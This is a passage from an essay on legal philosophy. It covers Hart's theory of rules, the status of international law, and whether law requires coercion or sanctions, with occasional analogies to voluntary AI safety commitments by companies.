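The pressure has to support the rule in general, but people need not feel it in every case. Hart mentions a hardened swindler who leaves without paying his rent and feels no pressure to pay, but still had an obligation to do so. Someone who breaks a promise that nobody else knew about has also broken an obligation, because the group insists that people keep promises.

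This account fits the shared rules of a group better than personal moral convictions. A vegetarian in a village of butchers may believe that everyone has a duty not to eat meat, and she is not misusing the word "duty" even though nobody there presses anyone to stop. In a postscript published after his death, Hart accepted that his account of rules as social practices covers only conventional rules. His three features are therefore a good test of whether a company's safety promise binds it socially, but a promise that fails the test might still bind the company morally.

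### The internal point of view

Someone who watches a road junction can predict that traffic will probably stop when the light turns red, just as they can predict rain from clouds. Drivers can make the same prediction, but they also treat the red light as a reason to stop and to criticise anyone who doesn't. Hart called this attitude the internal point of view, in which a person treats a rule as a standard for her own and other people's conduct.

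An outsider, such as an anthropologist, can report that drivers accept the rule without accepting it himself. But if he records only what people do and what happens to them afterwards, he cannot describe them as having a rule at all. Some members of the group may see the rule in much the same way as this observer. They pay attention to it only to avoid unpleasant consequences, and "you'll probably get caught" is all they need to say about it. Hart thought that most societies contain both people who accept the rules and people who only want to avoid the consequences of breaking them, and that the predictive theory in effect defined the first group out of existence.

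The internal point of view does not require moral approval. Hart notes in a later chapter, *Laws and Morals*, that people may accept a legal system because of long-term self-interest, concern for others, unreflecting tradition or a wish to do as others do. A developer could therefore accept a safety rule because it expects the rule to be good for business in the long run, as long as it uses the rule as a standard and treats its own breaches as failures. It has not accepted the rule if it complies only when it calculates that a breach would cost more.

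### Powers and promises

Some laws do not order anyone to do anything. In *The Variety of Laws*, Hart gives examples such as laws that let private people make wills, contracts and marriages, and laws that let a judge try cases or a county council make by-laws. These laws confer powers that people can use if they wish.

An English will, for example, normally needs two witnesses. If someone signs theirs in front of only one, the will is invalid, but they have not committed an offence or wronged anyone. Austin's followers tried to fit such cases into his theory by treating invalidity, or "nullity", as the sanction for failing to follow the rule.

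Hart gave two reasons why invalidity is not a sanction. First, it may help the person who failed to meet the conditions. A boy sued on a contract may be delighted to learn that he was too young to make it. Second, a rule can survive without the sanction that supports it. If Parliament abolished the penalties for theft, "do not steal" would still make sense as a standard of conduct. But if a will were valid however many witnesses it had, there would be no rule requiring two. Similarly, a football team's failure to score when it misses the goal is part of having a scoring rule, not a punishment for missing.

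Kanowitz (1966), in *The Place of Sanctions in Professor H.L.A. Hart's Concept of Law*, objected that Hart looked only at the people who benefit from these rules. In his example, a buyer and a seller agree orally on a land sale, although a statute requires such agreements to be in writing. The seller backs out, and the court refuses to help the buyer. Kanowitz thought it equally plausible to say that the law imposes a duty not to sell land except in writing, and that the buyer suffers for breaching it.

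The buyer has lost something, but he seems to have done nothing wrong. No one would reproach him for making an oral agreement, as they would if he had stolen the land. Kanowitz's objection works better where legislators use invalidity to discourage something. For example, consumer law makes some unfair contract terms void partly to stop companies from using them. But "do not use unfair terms" would still make sense as a standard if the terms were valid, so Hart's second answer distinguishes this case from that of the will.

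Kanowitz also doubted that the law confers these powers. He imagined two cave-dwellers who agree to help each other move heavy rocks. One helps, the other refuses to help in return, and the first goes to take five gourds from him by force. Kanowitz concluded that the power to make an agreement effective existed before any law, and that the law only recognises this power or declines to recognise it. But a gunman can also take gourds by force. If the first man feels entitled to them, he is relying on a rule that agreements create obligations.

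Hart thought that all promising depends on a simple power-conferring rule, which lets a person take on a new obligation by using certain words. In *Laws and Morals* he argued that people need this device because they divide up their work and have to rely on what others will do later. A promise can therefore bind without a statute. But if a company announces that it will test its models before release, the announcement creates this kind of obligation only if people accept a rule that such announcements count as promises.

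### Three defects and their cures

Hart called rules that impose duties "primary rules". Secondary rules determine how people identify and change primary rules, and how they decide whether someone has broken one. Hart showed why a society needs secondary rules by imagining a society without them.

Suppose a fishing village has rules against violence, theft, and fishing during the spawning season. Everyone learned the rules as a child and most people accept them, but there is no council, court or written law. Hart thought that only a small group with close ties and stable surroundings could live this way for long.

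Its first defect is uncertainty. If two families disagree about whether the fishing ban covers crabs, no text or person has the authority to settle the question. The remedy is a rule of recognition, an accepted way of identifying the group's rules. The village might carve its rules on a stone by the harbour, but the villagers would also have to treat the inscription as the proper way to settle doubts.

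The second defect is rigidity. If the fish begin to spawn a month earlier, the villagers cannot decide to move the closed season. They can only wait while people gradually stop criticising one practice and start criticising another. In an extreme case, they could not release each other from duties or transfer the benefit of them. Rules of change cure this by empowering someone, perhaps a council of elders, to introduce and repeal rules. Other rules of change let private people alter their own legal positions, for example by making contracts or selling a boat. Hart credited Kelsen with showing that making a contract is like using a small legislative power.

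The third defect is that unorganised social pressure is inefficient. The villagers may agree that fishing in the closed season is wrong but argue for years about whether one man did it, and if his accusers punish him themselves they may start a feud. Rules of adjudication remedy this by settling who decides whether someone has broken a rule, and by what procedure. Hart thought that lacking official judges is a much more serious weakness than lacking official punishment, and that many societies had judges long before they had official punishment. Most legal systems later restricted private violence and gave judges the power to order penalties.

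Hart regards each of these cures as a step from the pre-legal world towards law, and all three together as enough to make a legal system. The story is meant to show what each kind of rule does, so it does not matter whether any real village went through these stages.

### The rule of recognition

In *The Foundations of a Legal System*, Hart followed a chain of authority much like Kelsen's, from an Oxfordshire by-law through a minister's order and a statute to the rule that what the Queen in Parliament enacts is law. The chain ends there because no further rule sets a test that this one must pass.

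Hart replaced Kelsen's basic norm with a rule that exists because courts, officials and private people use it to identify the law. In his view this rule is neither valid nor invalid, because a law is valid when it passes the rule's tests. He compared asking whether the rule is valid to asking whether the standard metre bar in Paris, which people used to check all other measurements in metres, was itself correct. An observer can find out whether a country has such a rule by watching how its courts decide what counts as law.

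Like Kelsen, Hart held that a widely ignored law can still be valid, but he thought long disuse repeals a law only if the system's rule of recognition provides for this. He also allowed that people can sensibly discuss whether a rule is valid under a system that no longer exists, as teachers of Roman law do.

### Two conditions for a legal system

Hart gave two conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for a legal system to exist:

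- People generally obey the rules of conduct that are valid by the system's tests.
- Officials accept the rule of recognition and the rules of change and adjudication as common standards for official conduct.

Private citizens need to meet only the first condition, obedience, and may obey from fear, habit or any other motive. Hart thought that many citizens of a modern state know little about its constitution and simply obey "the law". Officials must also treat the test of legal validity as a shared standard. If each judge applied Acts of Parliament merely as a personal practice and did not criticise colleagues who ignored them, there would be no such standard and so no single legal system.

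The second condition looks circular, though the circle seems harmless. Secondary rules determine who the officials are, and those rules exist only because officials accept them. But an observer could first identify the people whose decisions in disputes the population generally follows, and then ask whether they share any standards.

A legal system can meet both conditions even if only its officials take the internal point of view. Hart remarked that such a society might be "deplorably sheeplike" and that the sheep might end up in the slaughterhouse, but he still said it had a legal system. During a revolution or an enemy occupation, officials may go on applying the old rules after the population has stopped obeying them. Hart thought there was no exact moment when the old system ceases to exist.

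Neither condition includes sanctions. However, in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), in a passage Kanowitz quotes, Hart had called it plausible that a legal system must provide sanctions for some of its rules, but dismissed the idea that every law must have one.

### Voluntary co-operation in a coercive system

In *Laws and Morals*, Hart explained why sanctions matter even if they are not part of the meaning of "obligation". He began by assuming that most people want to go on living. They are vulnerable to attack and depend on scarce resources, so they need rules that restrict violence, protect property and make promises reliable. The rest of the argument has five steps.

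1. People are roughly equal in strength. Nobody can dominate everyone else for long without help, because even the strongest person has to sleep. Nearly everyone therefore gains from a system of mutual restraint.
2. Altruism is limited. Angels would not need rules against harming each other, and devils who did not care what happened to themselves could not be held to any. Human beings are somewhere in between.
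3. Understanding and strength of will are also limited. Many people can see that the rules serve their long-term interests, but all are sometimes tempted to put immediate gains first, and some will try to enjoy the protection of the rules while breaking them.
4. If nobody could coerce the rule-breakers, it would be foolish for others to keep the rules, except in a very small and close-knit society. They would bear the costs of restraint and be open to exploitation.
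5. Because people are roughly equal, those who are willing to co-operate will normally be stronger together than any likely combination of rule-breakers. They can therefore make coercion work.

Hart concluded that reason demands "voluntary co-operation in a coercive system". He thought sanctions were needed to guarantee that people who would obey voluntarily are not sacrificed to those who would not, rather than as the normal motive for obedience.

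This role for sanctions differs from making disobedience unprofitable, which a fine would have to do in the prisoner's dilemma between two AI developers. Suppose instead that each developer would willingly run the safety test, without any threat, if it were sure that the other would too. A credible fine could give each that assurance, even if the authorities never had to collect it.

Hart called the need for sanctions in a national legal system a "natural necessity". He meant that it follows from facts about human beings that could have been different, not from the definition of law or from historical accident. Joseph Raz later imagined a society of angels to test what happens to law without those facts. Even if Hart was right about human beings, his argument shows only that a society needs sanctions for some of its rules.

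The argument requires only that enough people cooperate willingly to make coercion possible, and it does not show that everyone subject to coercion benefits from it. Hart acknowledged that those who cooperate may then use their power to keep others down, as slave-owning societies did. The oppressed have much to fear from the system and perhaps no reason to be loyal to it.

### International law

International law is a difficult case for anyone who thinks law requires sanctions. States regard many of its rules as binding, but there is no world legislature or police force, and international courts generally need the consent of the states involved to hear a case. In Chapter X of *The Concept of Law*, Hart argued that international law is nevertheless law, though it is not a legal system.

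Hart argued that international law can bind states without organised sanctions, and that denying this repeats Austin's mistake of defining obligation by the likelihood of punishment. The way states behave suggests that the rules impose obligations. States press each other to comply, base claims on the rules, and treat a breach as justifying retaliation or demands for compensation. When they break the rules, they usually try to conceal or dispute the facts instead of denying that the rules bind them.

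The sceptic might instead argue that states, like individuals, need protection from rule-breakers if they are to co-operate voluntarily. But Hart thought that this argument depended on facts that do not hold between states. States differ enormously in strength, so there is no guarantee that the law-abiding ones could overpower an aggressor, and trying to do so could start a disastrous war. Aggression between states is also public, and even a strong state takes a large risk by starting a war, so organised sanctions would add little to the existing deterrents. The UN Charter provides for collective force, but Hart noted that the great powers' veto was likely to block it.

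This reply explains why sanctions between states are hard to organise, but not why law-abiding states can do without the protection sanctions provide. In *Laws and Morals*, Hart wrote that the disparities between states had confined international law to matters that did not affect "vital" issues. He seems to think that rules without organised sanctions can impose real obligations, but that there may be a limit to how much they can require of the strongest parties.

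Another source of doubt was the view that a sovereign state can be bound only by obligations it has imposed on itself. Payandeh (2010), in *The Concept of International Law in the Jurisprudence of H.L.A. Hart*, traces this view to the German jurist Georg Jellinek and others. Hart answered that people have to know the international rules before they can say how independent a state is. He also pointed to new states, such as Iraq in 1932 and Israel in 1948, which were bound by general international law as soon as they came into existence. Even an obligation that a state takes on by consent requires an earlier rule that consent creates obligations, and so does an obligation that a company takes on by signing a voluntary commitment.

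Austin had classed international law as a kind of morality. Lesser (2014), in *H.L.A. Hart on International Law*, treats whether it is morality or law as the central question of the chapter, and finds that Hart considered it genuine law. Hart noticed that states arguing about international law cite treaties, precedents and legal writers rather than simply appealing to conscience. Many of the rules are also morally indifferent. For example, it may matter a great deal that states have a fixed rule about the extent of their territorial waters, but not which of several reasonable distances they choose.

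Hart was much less willing to call these rules a system. In his view, international law lacked the rules of change and adjudication that provide for a legislature and courts, and arguably had no rule of recognition either. Kelsen had proposed that the basic norm of international law is that states ought to behave as they have customarily behaved. Hart thought this added nothing, because it means only that states that accept certain rules ought to follow them. He concluded that the rules of international law "constitute not a system but a set of rules".

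The rules in a set can still bind, but without a rule of recognition, a new rule cannot become binding simply by passing an accepted test, as a new Act of Parliament does. In international law, states have to accept each rule as a standard in its own right. Hart thought international law might be moving towards a more developed structure. It would be a sign of this if treaties came to bind states that had not signed them.

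Legal philosophers and international lawyers have criticised this part of the chapter more than the rest. Jeremy Waldron, in *International Law*, an essay on Chapter X, praised what Hart wrote about sovereignty and sanctions but found his treatment of secondary rules obtuse. Good evidence supports Waldron. When Hart was writing, the Statute of the International Court of Justice already listed treaties, custom and general principles among the sources the Court should apply. States also followed established rules for making and ending treaties, which many of them later codified in the Vienna Convention of 1969.

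In 2006, a study group of the International Law Commission, the UN body that helps to develop and codify international law, declared that international law is a system and cited Hart as holding the opposite view. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *International Law*, the group contrasted a system with a "random collection" of norms. But the rules of a set, in Hart's sense, may fit together well and still lack a common test of membership, so the group's conclusion does not by itself refute him.

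Payandeh argues that Hart's comparison was unfair because Hart had mainly criminal and private law in mind. The contrast with international law is less convincing once constitutional law is included, because constitutions also regulate bodies that are very hard to coerce, such as governments and parliaments. Payandeh proposes asking whether international institutions can make, apply and enforce law, even if they look nothing like a national parliament or court. This seems a better question, since Hart introduced secondary rules to fix practical defects.

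Lefkowitz (2020), in *H.L.A. Hart*, defends Hart against his critics by arguing that he denied only that international law is a legal system, and that few of them would reject this claim if they understood it properly. One could support this reading by looking at the role of officials. In a national system, a separate group of officials identifies and applies the law, and the system can survive even if most citizens merely obey. States, by contrast, largely make, interpret and enforce international law themselves. If they stopped accepting it, no body of officials would keep it going. On this view, international law may contain some secondary rules and still not be a legal system. This view is plausible, but milder than what Hart wrote about the missing rules of change and adjudication.

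Hart's method offers another defence. He took the law of a modern state as his central case and compared less clear cases with it. In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, he wrote that justifying the use of the word "law" for such a varied range of cases was a secondary matter. On this reading, Chapter X was meant only to show that rules can be law without any secondary rules, so Hart had no need to describe international institutions in detail. This would explain his thin description but does not make it accurate, and Pavel (2018), in *Is International Law a Hartian Legal System?*, points out that Hart was writing at the end of the 1950s. A reader can therefore accept his argument that international law binds without organised sanctions and still think that he underestimated how much of a system it had become.

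## Whether law needs coercion at all

Standards that carry no penalties can be law only if law can exist without coercion. If it cannot, a critic can show that the White House accord is not law simply by pointing out that it has no enforcement mechanism.

Few legal philosophers now think that every legal norm needs its own sanction, but they still disagree about whether a whole legal system could exist without sanctions. If it could not, standards without sanctions would not form a legal system on their own. One such standard could still be law if it belonged to a system with sanctions elsewhere, just as a legal definition of parking is law even though the definition itself carries no sanction.

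Raponi, in *Is Coercion Necessary for Law?* (2015), points out that Hart's criticism of Austin showed only that threats are not enough to make law. Someone could agree with Hart and still hold that law requires threats. Raponi turns to Joseph Raz for the stronger conclusion that law can exist without sanctions.

### The society of angels

In *Practical Reason and Norms*, Raz argues in six steps against James Madison's claim in *The Federalist* that "if men were angels, no government would be necessary."

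1. Imagine rational beings who have more than enough reason to obey the law whether or not anyone would punish them, and who know this. They are not saints. They pursue their own interests when they think it right to do so, and they can be mistaken.
2. They would disagree about values and about the best policies for putting them into practice, so they would need a legislature.
3. They would disagree about what the legislature's rules meant, and the rules would sometimes leave several outcomes open, so they would need courts.
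4. They would sometimes misjudge the facts or misread the law and harm each other by accident, so they would need rules about who must put the damage right.
5. Their legislature would not bother to enact sanctions, because everyone would obey without them.
6. If their institutions had all the other features of a legal system, everyone would recognise them as one.

Raz concluded that a legal system without sanctions is "humanly impossible but logically possible".

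Goodwill is not enough to coordinate people. Angels who would hate to hurt anyone would still crash if half of them drove on the left and half on the right, so somebody has to choose a side, even though the angels don't care which. Lukina, in *Angels, Demons, Us* (2026), adds that an authority may also know more than the angels do, for example about handling dangerous materials, and can save them the time of working everything out from first principles.

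The angels might instead develop a custom of driving on the left. Lukina answers, following the legal philosopher John Finnis, that a legislature can produce clear solutions faster than custom can as problems change. Raz's argument does not depend on this answer, though, because he concludes only that angels could have law, not that they would need it.

Raponi argues that rules about accidents do not bring coercion back, because compensation differs from a punitive sanction, which is meant to deter people from breaking the law. If an angel reverses into her neighbour's fence and a court orders her to pay £200, the money compensates the neighbour for the damage. The angel also pays without resisting, so the court needs no power to seize her money.

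The last step is the easiest to dispute, because it predicts what people would call an imaginary institution. Anyone who thinks that coercion is part of the meaning of "law" will reject the prediction. It still seems reasonable, because a visitor who found statutes, judges and arguments about how to interpret the statutes would probably say that the angels had law, even though they had no prisons.

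### Schauer: typical but not necessary

The American legal philosopher Frederick Schauer accepted that law can exist without coercion, but he complained in *The Force of Law* (2015) that legal philosophers had therefore neglected coercion. According to Andrew Stumpff Morrison's *Law Is the Command of the Sovereign* (2016), Schauer compared coercion to flight in birds. Flying is not essential to being a bird, since some birds cannot fly, but it is still central to what birds are like. On this view, coercion is similarly central to law, which "makes us do things we do not want to do", in a line quoted in The New Rambler's *Coercion and the Law*.

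Schauer's claim is about law as people usually experience it, and it does not imply that every norm, or even every legal system, must be coercive. By coercion he meant the threat of punishment or other harm, not rewards. Ladavac (2016), in *Coercion and Sanctions as Elements of Normative Systems*, describes him as treating coercion as necessary to law, but that is stronger than his own statement that there "can be, and sometimes is, law without coercion".

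Adams suggests in *Coercive Law* that Schauer tries to win the argument by changing the subject. That is fair for the dispute with Raz, since Schauer leaves Raz's conclusion intact. Raponi's more serious objection is that philosophers who take the usual features of national law as their guide may prejudge unusual cases, such as international law, before asking whether coercion is essential.

### Himma: no legal system without sanctions

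Another American philosopher, Kenneth Einar Himma, rejected Raz's conclusion. He argued in *Coercion and the Nature of Law* (2020) that a system counts as law only if it authorises coercive sanctions for breaching some of the mandatory norms that govern people other than officials. This "Coercion Thesis" applies to whole systems, so individual rules can lack sanctions, including rules about making wills, duties of judges and even some duties of ordinary citizens.

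Himma used "coercion" narrowly, to mean punishment severe enough to have a realistic chance of deterring people. Adams suggests that a £5 parking fine in Kensington and Chelsea, a wealthy part of London, would probably not count as coercive for some residents, though a £10,000 fine might. Damages for breach of contract do not generally count either, Himma reasoned, because a supplier who pays the value of the goods he failed to deliver is no worse off than if he had delivered them.

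Adams replies that this is the wrong comparison. If a supplier fails to deliver machinery worth £500,000, contract law makes him pay, and officials will take the money if he refuses. Without contract law, he could walk away without paying. Adams seems to be right, and his point shows that the narrow definition has odd results. Under it, a country that relied entirely on compensation, with bailiffs to collect it, would have no legal system. Adams observes that a bowl of oranges and pears is still a fruit bowl, even if apples are the paradigm of fruit.

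Himma's main argument for the thesis is about what law is for.

1. Law is an artefact, and artefacts are defined by their functions.
2. To find the function of law, ask what problem people need it to solve.
3. Without law, self-interested people competing for scarce goods would have to spend so much effort defending themselves and their belongings that they could not live even minimally satisfying lives. The function of law is therefore to keep the peace among them.
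4. Only a system with sanctions against violence and theft can do this, so only such a system is law.

This also explains Himma's answer to Raz. According to Lukina, Himma saw no plausible reason to adopt a concept of law that departs from what human beings are and what they do with law.

The second step is doubtful. Adams suggests that people in a world without knives might most need one to fight off a wild animal, but what defines a knife is that it is a tool for cutting, which makes it useful for that job and many others. Likewise, keeping the peace may be the most important thing people do with law without being what makes it law. Parliament passed the Metropolis Management Act of 1855 to co-ordinate building work in London, and such co-ordination would have been useful even in a city of angels.

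Himma also argued that sanctions are needed to explain how law gives people reasons to comply. Adams answers with the example of the rule that an American president must be at least 35. No sanction backs it, but a party has good reason not to nominate a 30-year-old, because the courts would probably set the appointment aside.

Even if Himma is right about what human beings need, Raz had already agreed that they could not have a legal system without sanctions. Some evidence suggests that both men were too pessimistic. Lukina cites the anthropologist Fernanda Pirie's work on villages in Ladakh, where people dealt with even serious wrongs through meetings aimed at reconciliation. But it isn't clear that these villages had a legal system, and Hart had already made an exception for very small, close-knit societies.

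### Morrison: every law is a command

Morrison makes the strongest claim of the four. He argues that state coercion is part of the definition of law and that Hart's case against the command theory was unsound from the start. He also thinks an individual rule is not law in the central sense if the state systematically fails to enforce it and people know this.

Hart argues that the rules for making contracts and wills are not commands. Morrison responds by restating contract law as a conditional command: anyone who makes a valid agreement must keep it or pay damages, and if she resists the sheriff who comes to collect, officers will arrest her. Morrison uses "coercion" to mean force of this kind, which may be several steps away from the rule.

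The restatement links the rules of contract to force, but it does not show that they are commands like "do not steal", since a person who never makes a contract has not disobeyed anyone.

Hart had also asked who could be giving the commands in a democracy, where even legislators have to follow rules. Morrison answers with the example of a frail old king and ten nobles. Any two nobles could overpower the king, but each obeys because he expects the others to obey and knows they would probably kill him if he rebelled alone. Morrison says the group is "locked" into this pattern, and he defines the sovereign as the source of the instructions people follow in such a pattern. In the United States, the sovereign is the Constitution together with the president, Congress and the courts.

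Morrison uses the same idea against Raz. Suppose two bodies in the society of angels issue contradictory edicts, both titled "The Law". The angels want to obey the law but can't tell which edict it is. Morrison thinks they face this problem because Raz has removed the possibility of state coercion.

But Morrison's story about the king points to a solution without coercion. The king can use force only because his guards obey him, and they obey because they expect everyone else to. His force therefore depends on a shared expectation about who is in charge. Morrison compares this pattern to a common language and to the standard keyboard layout, neither of which normally needs police. Angels could settle on one legislature in the same way, perhaps because it was there first. Unlike the nobles, who must be threatened because they would gain by overthrowing the king, the angels have no motive to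 overthrow the legislature as long as they care more about having common rules than about which body makes them.

### Narrow and wide senses of coercion

In *The Forces in Law*, Nunez (2017) argues that much of the dispute comes from people using the same words differently. He uses "coercion" for any legal consequence that applies regardless of a person's will, even a pleasant one. Ekow Yankah, another critic of Hart, uses it for any pressure strong enough to compel someone to act in a certain way.

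In Nunez's sense, the angel who has to pay £200 for the fence is subject to coercion, even if she pays gladly. He and Raz could then agree about everything that happens in the angels' society and differ only in how they describe it. This wide sense makes it easier to show that law is always coercive, but makes the conclusion less interesting. A chess club may move a losing player down its rankings whether he likes it or not, so coercion of this kind cannot distinguish law from the rules of a club.

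Other disagreements disappear once we distinguish single laws from whole legal systems. Himma agrees with Hart that a single law can lack sanctions, and Schauer agrees with Raz that a whole system can lack them. Two disputes remain. Raz and Himma disagree about whether a system with no sanctions could be law. Morrison disagrees with both about a single rule that the state never enforces, such as the forgotten by-law against ball games.

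An AI safety standard without a penalty could satisfy both Himma and Raz if it were a valid part of a national legal system that punishes other breaches. Morrison would still ask whether a court or an official would ever act on it. A set of standards that had no penalties and belonged to no larger legal system would fail Himma's and Morrison's tests, but not necessarily Raz's.

### The beekeepers' association

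Suppose forty beekeepers in a valley have formed an association. Its rules require them all to treat their hives for mites in the first week of August, because mites from an untreated hive can spread to the others. The members can change the rules at an annual meeting, and a tribunal of three decides disputes. The tribunal can declare that someone has broken a rule, but it can't fine, suspend or expel her, and no outside court will enforce its rulings. Every member has followed every rule for twenty years.

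Raz would probably deny that the association has a legal system, because he held that law claims supreme authority within a society, and the association claims authority only over beekeeping. Adding fines would not change this. Raponi notes that employers, churches and social clubs also penalise their members.

To isolate the question of coercion, suppose instead that the beekeepers are the whole population of an island with no other government, and that their rulebook also covers land, trade and family life. Raz could now call their system law. Schauer could agree, but would consider it atypical because it lacks coercion. Himma would deny that it is a legal system, however well it works. Morrison would deny it too, unless the islanders would in fact use force against anyone who defied the tribunal.

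Then one member, Ruth, skips the August treatment to save £300. The tribunal rules against her, and she ignores it.

Ruth has deliberately defied the tribunal, which Raz's angels would not do, although they might mistake the date. Raz could still say that the rule is valid and that the island has a legal system, because one breach does not make the system ineffective. But he would expect trouble, since he thought that weakness of will and conflicting interests make sanctions necessary among human beings. If the others copied Ruth until hardly anyone followed the rules, the legal system would become ineffective and so cease to exist.

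For Himma, the islanders' rules were never a legal system, so Ruth's defiance would not change their status, though it would show why people need such a system. The islanders could meet his condition by introducing penalties, but only if these were large enough to deter people. A £5 fine would do little to deter someone who saves £300 by breaking the rule.

Morrison would want to know what the islanders do next. If they restrain Ruth and treat her hives by force, as everyone had expected, he could say that the rule was law all along. If they only grumble, it was not. On this view, the rule's status during those twenty years depended on how people would have responded to a breach that had not yet happened. That is possible, just as a rope has a breaking point before anyone tests it. But it means that a record of perfect compliance is weak evidence of whether a rule is law.

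Schauer would be more interested in why everyone complied for so long. He doubted that people often obey a law just because it is the law, and Morrison reports that the research Schauer assembled supports this doubt. The beekeepers may have treated their hives every August because they wanted healthy bees. If so, Ruth is the first member the rule required to act against her wishes, and the twenty years of compliance before her are weak evidence that the rule can influence anyone's behaviour. Similarly, if a developer has kept a safety promise only while doing so was convenient, its record is weak evidence that the promise can influence its behaviour.

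## Enforcement without a state, and the dispute over soft law

The islanders could have penalised Ruth without using force. Suppose the association owns the only honey extractor on the island, and the tribunal rules that nobody may lend it to a member who skips the August treatment. Ruth would save her £300 but lose her harvest, even though the tribunal has no officers. International lawyers have thought hard about arrangements like this because there is no world police force.

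### Self-help and reprisal

Kelsen defined law by its sanctions, so he had to find some in international law. He identified two, reprisals and war, both carried out by states against each other. A reprisal is an act that would normally be illegal but that the law permits in response to an earlier wrong. For example, if one state seizes another's merchant ships in breach of a treaty, the second may freeze the first's assets. War could be a sanction under the old doctrine that a state may fight only to answer a wrong.

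Edwards (2025) explains in *Hans Kelsen, international law and the 'primitive' legal order* that Kelsen compared these measures to blood revenge. A communal norm authorises the injured state to act, just as one authorises a murdered man's relatives, so Kelsen regarded the state as acting on the community's behalf. On his view, even a community without police has a monopoly on force, because any use of force is either a sanction the community has authorised or a wrong.

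For this to work, the community needs some shared understanding of which wrongs justify force. Kelsen thought that states had always had one, however informal or disputed. The injured party must be strong enough to act too, and Hart pointed out that this is often untrue between states. It also judges its own case, so two states can each claim that the other broke the treaty first and call their own attacks the sanction. Kelsen complained that international law did not require the response to match the injury, and considered this one of its worst defects. The law has since become stricter. The UN Charter allows states to use force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority, and peaceful countermeasures have to be proportionate.

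Kelsen called this kind of order "primitive", by which he mainly meant decentralised. He expected international law to develop courts and other central institutions as national legal systems had, and supported this with the theory that embryos repeat the evolution of their species, which biologists have since abandoned. Edwards also quotes him admitting in 1942 that he had chosen his interpretation to strengthen the parts of international law that supported it. Mitchell (2019), in *International Law as a Coercive Order*, argues that Kelsen later changed his account of the basic norm primarily to justify new institutions for imposing sanctions on states. These motives are a good reason to distrust his forecast, but they don't affect his simpler point that a sanction can belong to a legal order even if the victim carries it out.

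### Outcasting

In *Outcasting*, Hathaway and Shapiro (2011) describe a form of enforcement that can work without force or police. Outcasting means denying a rule-breaker the benefits of social cooperation and membership. They count this as coercion, though a narrower definition would cover only harm imposed by force if the person resists.

They reject the assumption that law has to be enforced as modern states enforce it, by the system's own officials using physical force. A legal system can instead exclude people, and it can leave enforcement to outsiders. The World Health Organization's own assembly, for example, may suspend the vote of a member that has not paid its dues. The World Trade Organization decides whether a state has broken the trade rules and, if the state does not comply, authorises the injured state to raise tariffs against it.

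Medieval Iceland had a legislature and courts from 930, but no police, public prosecutors or executive. A victim had to bring the case himself. If he won, the court might fine the wrongdoer three marks, and the penalty grew with each refusal to comply. A man who did not pay became a "lesser outlaw", who lost his property and had to leave the country for three years. If he stayed, he became a full outlaw, permanently outside the law's protection, and anyone who sheltered him could be outlawed too.

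Iceland, which Hathaway and Shapiro present as an example of outcasting, is a better example of enforcement without police than of enforcement without violence. Anyone could kill a full outlaw with impunity, and the man who had won the case against him was obliged to do so.

The WTO is a clearer example, and it also shows that outcasting works badly against a member on whom the others depend. Antigua won a case against the United States over restrictions on internet gambling, and an arbitrator authorised it to suspend obligations worth up to $21 million a year. Antigua had not done so when Hathaway and Shapiro wrote. More than half of its imports came from the United States, so a trade dispute would have hurt Antigua far more than the United States.

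It also works badly against a country that has little to lose. Burma was already so isolated in 2011 that other states had few benefits left to withdraw. Somebody has to notice the breach, too, which is hard when a ship discharges oil in the open sea. The exclusion then has to hold, and a port may need force to stop a substandard tanker if the crew starts the engines after being forbidden to sail.

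Retaliating in kind does not work when countries are protecting a shared resource. If one country releases chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the others cannot usefully punish it by releasing more of their own. The designers of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limits these chemicals, therefore had to add a benefit that only members receive and that can be withdrawn. Members get trading privileges that non-members lack, and a member that breaks the limits can lose them.

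Too much exclusion can destroy the cooperation it is meant to protect, which may be why most modern systems of this kind require a ruling before excluding anyone. Hathaway and Shapiro count public shaming as outcasting only when the law provides for it, as when a human rights treaty requires states to report to a committee that may criticise them.

Opinio Juris' *The Sovereigntist Premise of Hathaway and Shapiro's Outcasting* (2011) questions whether the theory is limited by its assumption that state sovereignty is still the foundation of international law. That may be a fair criticism of Hathaway and Shapiro's picture of international law, but outcasting does not depend on sovereignty, since beekeepers and Icelandic farmers have also used it.

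### Why bystanders would punish

A trader who turns away a cheat loses business, and it is not obvious why the trader should accept that loss if the cheat harmed somebody else. *What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2012) presents a mathematical model in which traders have a self-interested reason to do so.

In the model, two buyers deal repeatedly with one seller, and nobody can enforce their contracts. In an invented example, two bakeries each pay a mill £100 a month in advance for flour that costs the mill £60 to supply. Occasionally the mill can save the £60 by sending one of them useless flour. If only the cheated bakery stays away the next month, the mill loses £40 in profit, so it still gains by cheating. If both stay away, it loses £80, which is more than it saved.

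The bakeries first need to agree on what counts as cheating. Coarse flour may suit one bakery but ruin the other's cakes, and neither can check the other's judgement. Hadfield and Weingast therefore add an institution that publicly classifies conduct as wrongful or not. It might be a merchants' guild or the village elders, and it needs no power to punish anyone.

The second bakery also needs a reason to go without flour for the first one's sake. In the model, it joins the boycott because, if it kept buying, the mill and the first bakery would conclude that it no longer found the institution's rulings worth supporting. Neither would then expect another joint boycott, so the mill could cheat both bakeries freely.

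Suppose a month's flour costs the second bakery £100 and is worth £150 to it, and there is a one-in-five chance each month that the mill could profitably cheat it. If nothing deters the mill, the bakery gains an average of £20 a month, which is four-fifths of £150 minus the £100 price. If the institution would condemn half of the deliveries that the bakery considers cheating, deterring those is worth £15 a month to the bakery. Joining the boycott costs £20 once, so a bakery that expects to be in business for years gains by joining, provided that the other bakery is likely enough to join too.

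The rulings must be public, general and stable enough for people to predict the next one. There must be a single final arbiter, because if the bakeries understood a ruling differently, one might boycott alone and mistake the other's purchase for desertion. The arbiter should be neutral and listen to what the parties know about their own circumstances. The rules must also protect everyone whose help the boycott needs, but they need not protect anyone else. Hadfield and Weingast acknowledge that if two rich buyers can discipline the seller by themselves, the rules may leave a poor third buyer unprotected.

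Hadfield and Weingast prove that such an order could sustain itself, but their model does not explain how one starts, and it assumes that everybody can see what the seller delivered. They call it a legal order because an institution deliberately sets the standards and people largely avoid what it condemns. They admit that this definition is minimal. It might well cover a football league whose clubs refuse to play against a club that cheats.

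### Whether law comes in degrees

Soft law consists of norms in formal texts that are not legally binding but are meant to guide conduct and often do. Lawyers disagree about whether it is a weaker kind of law or not law at all.

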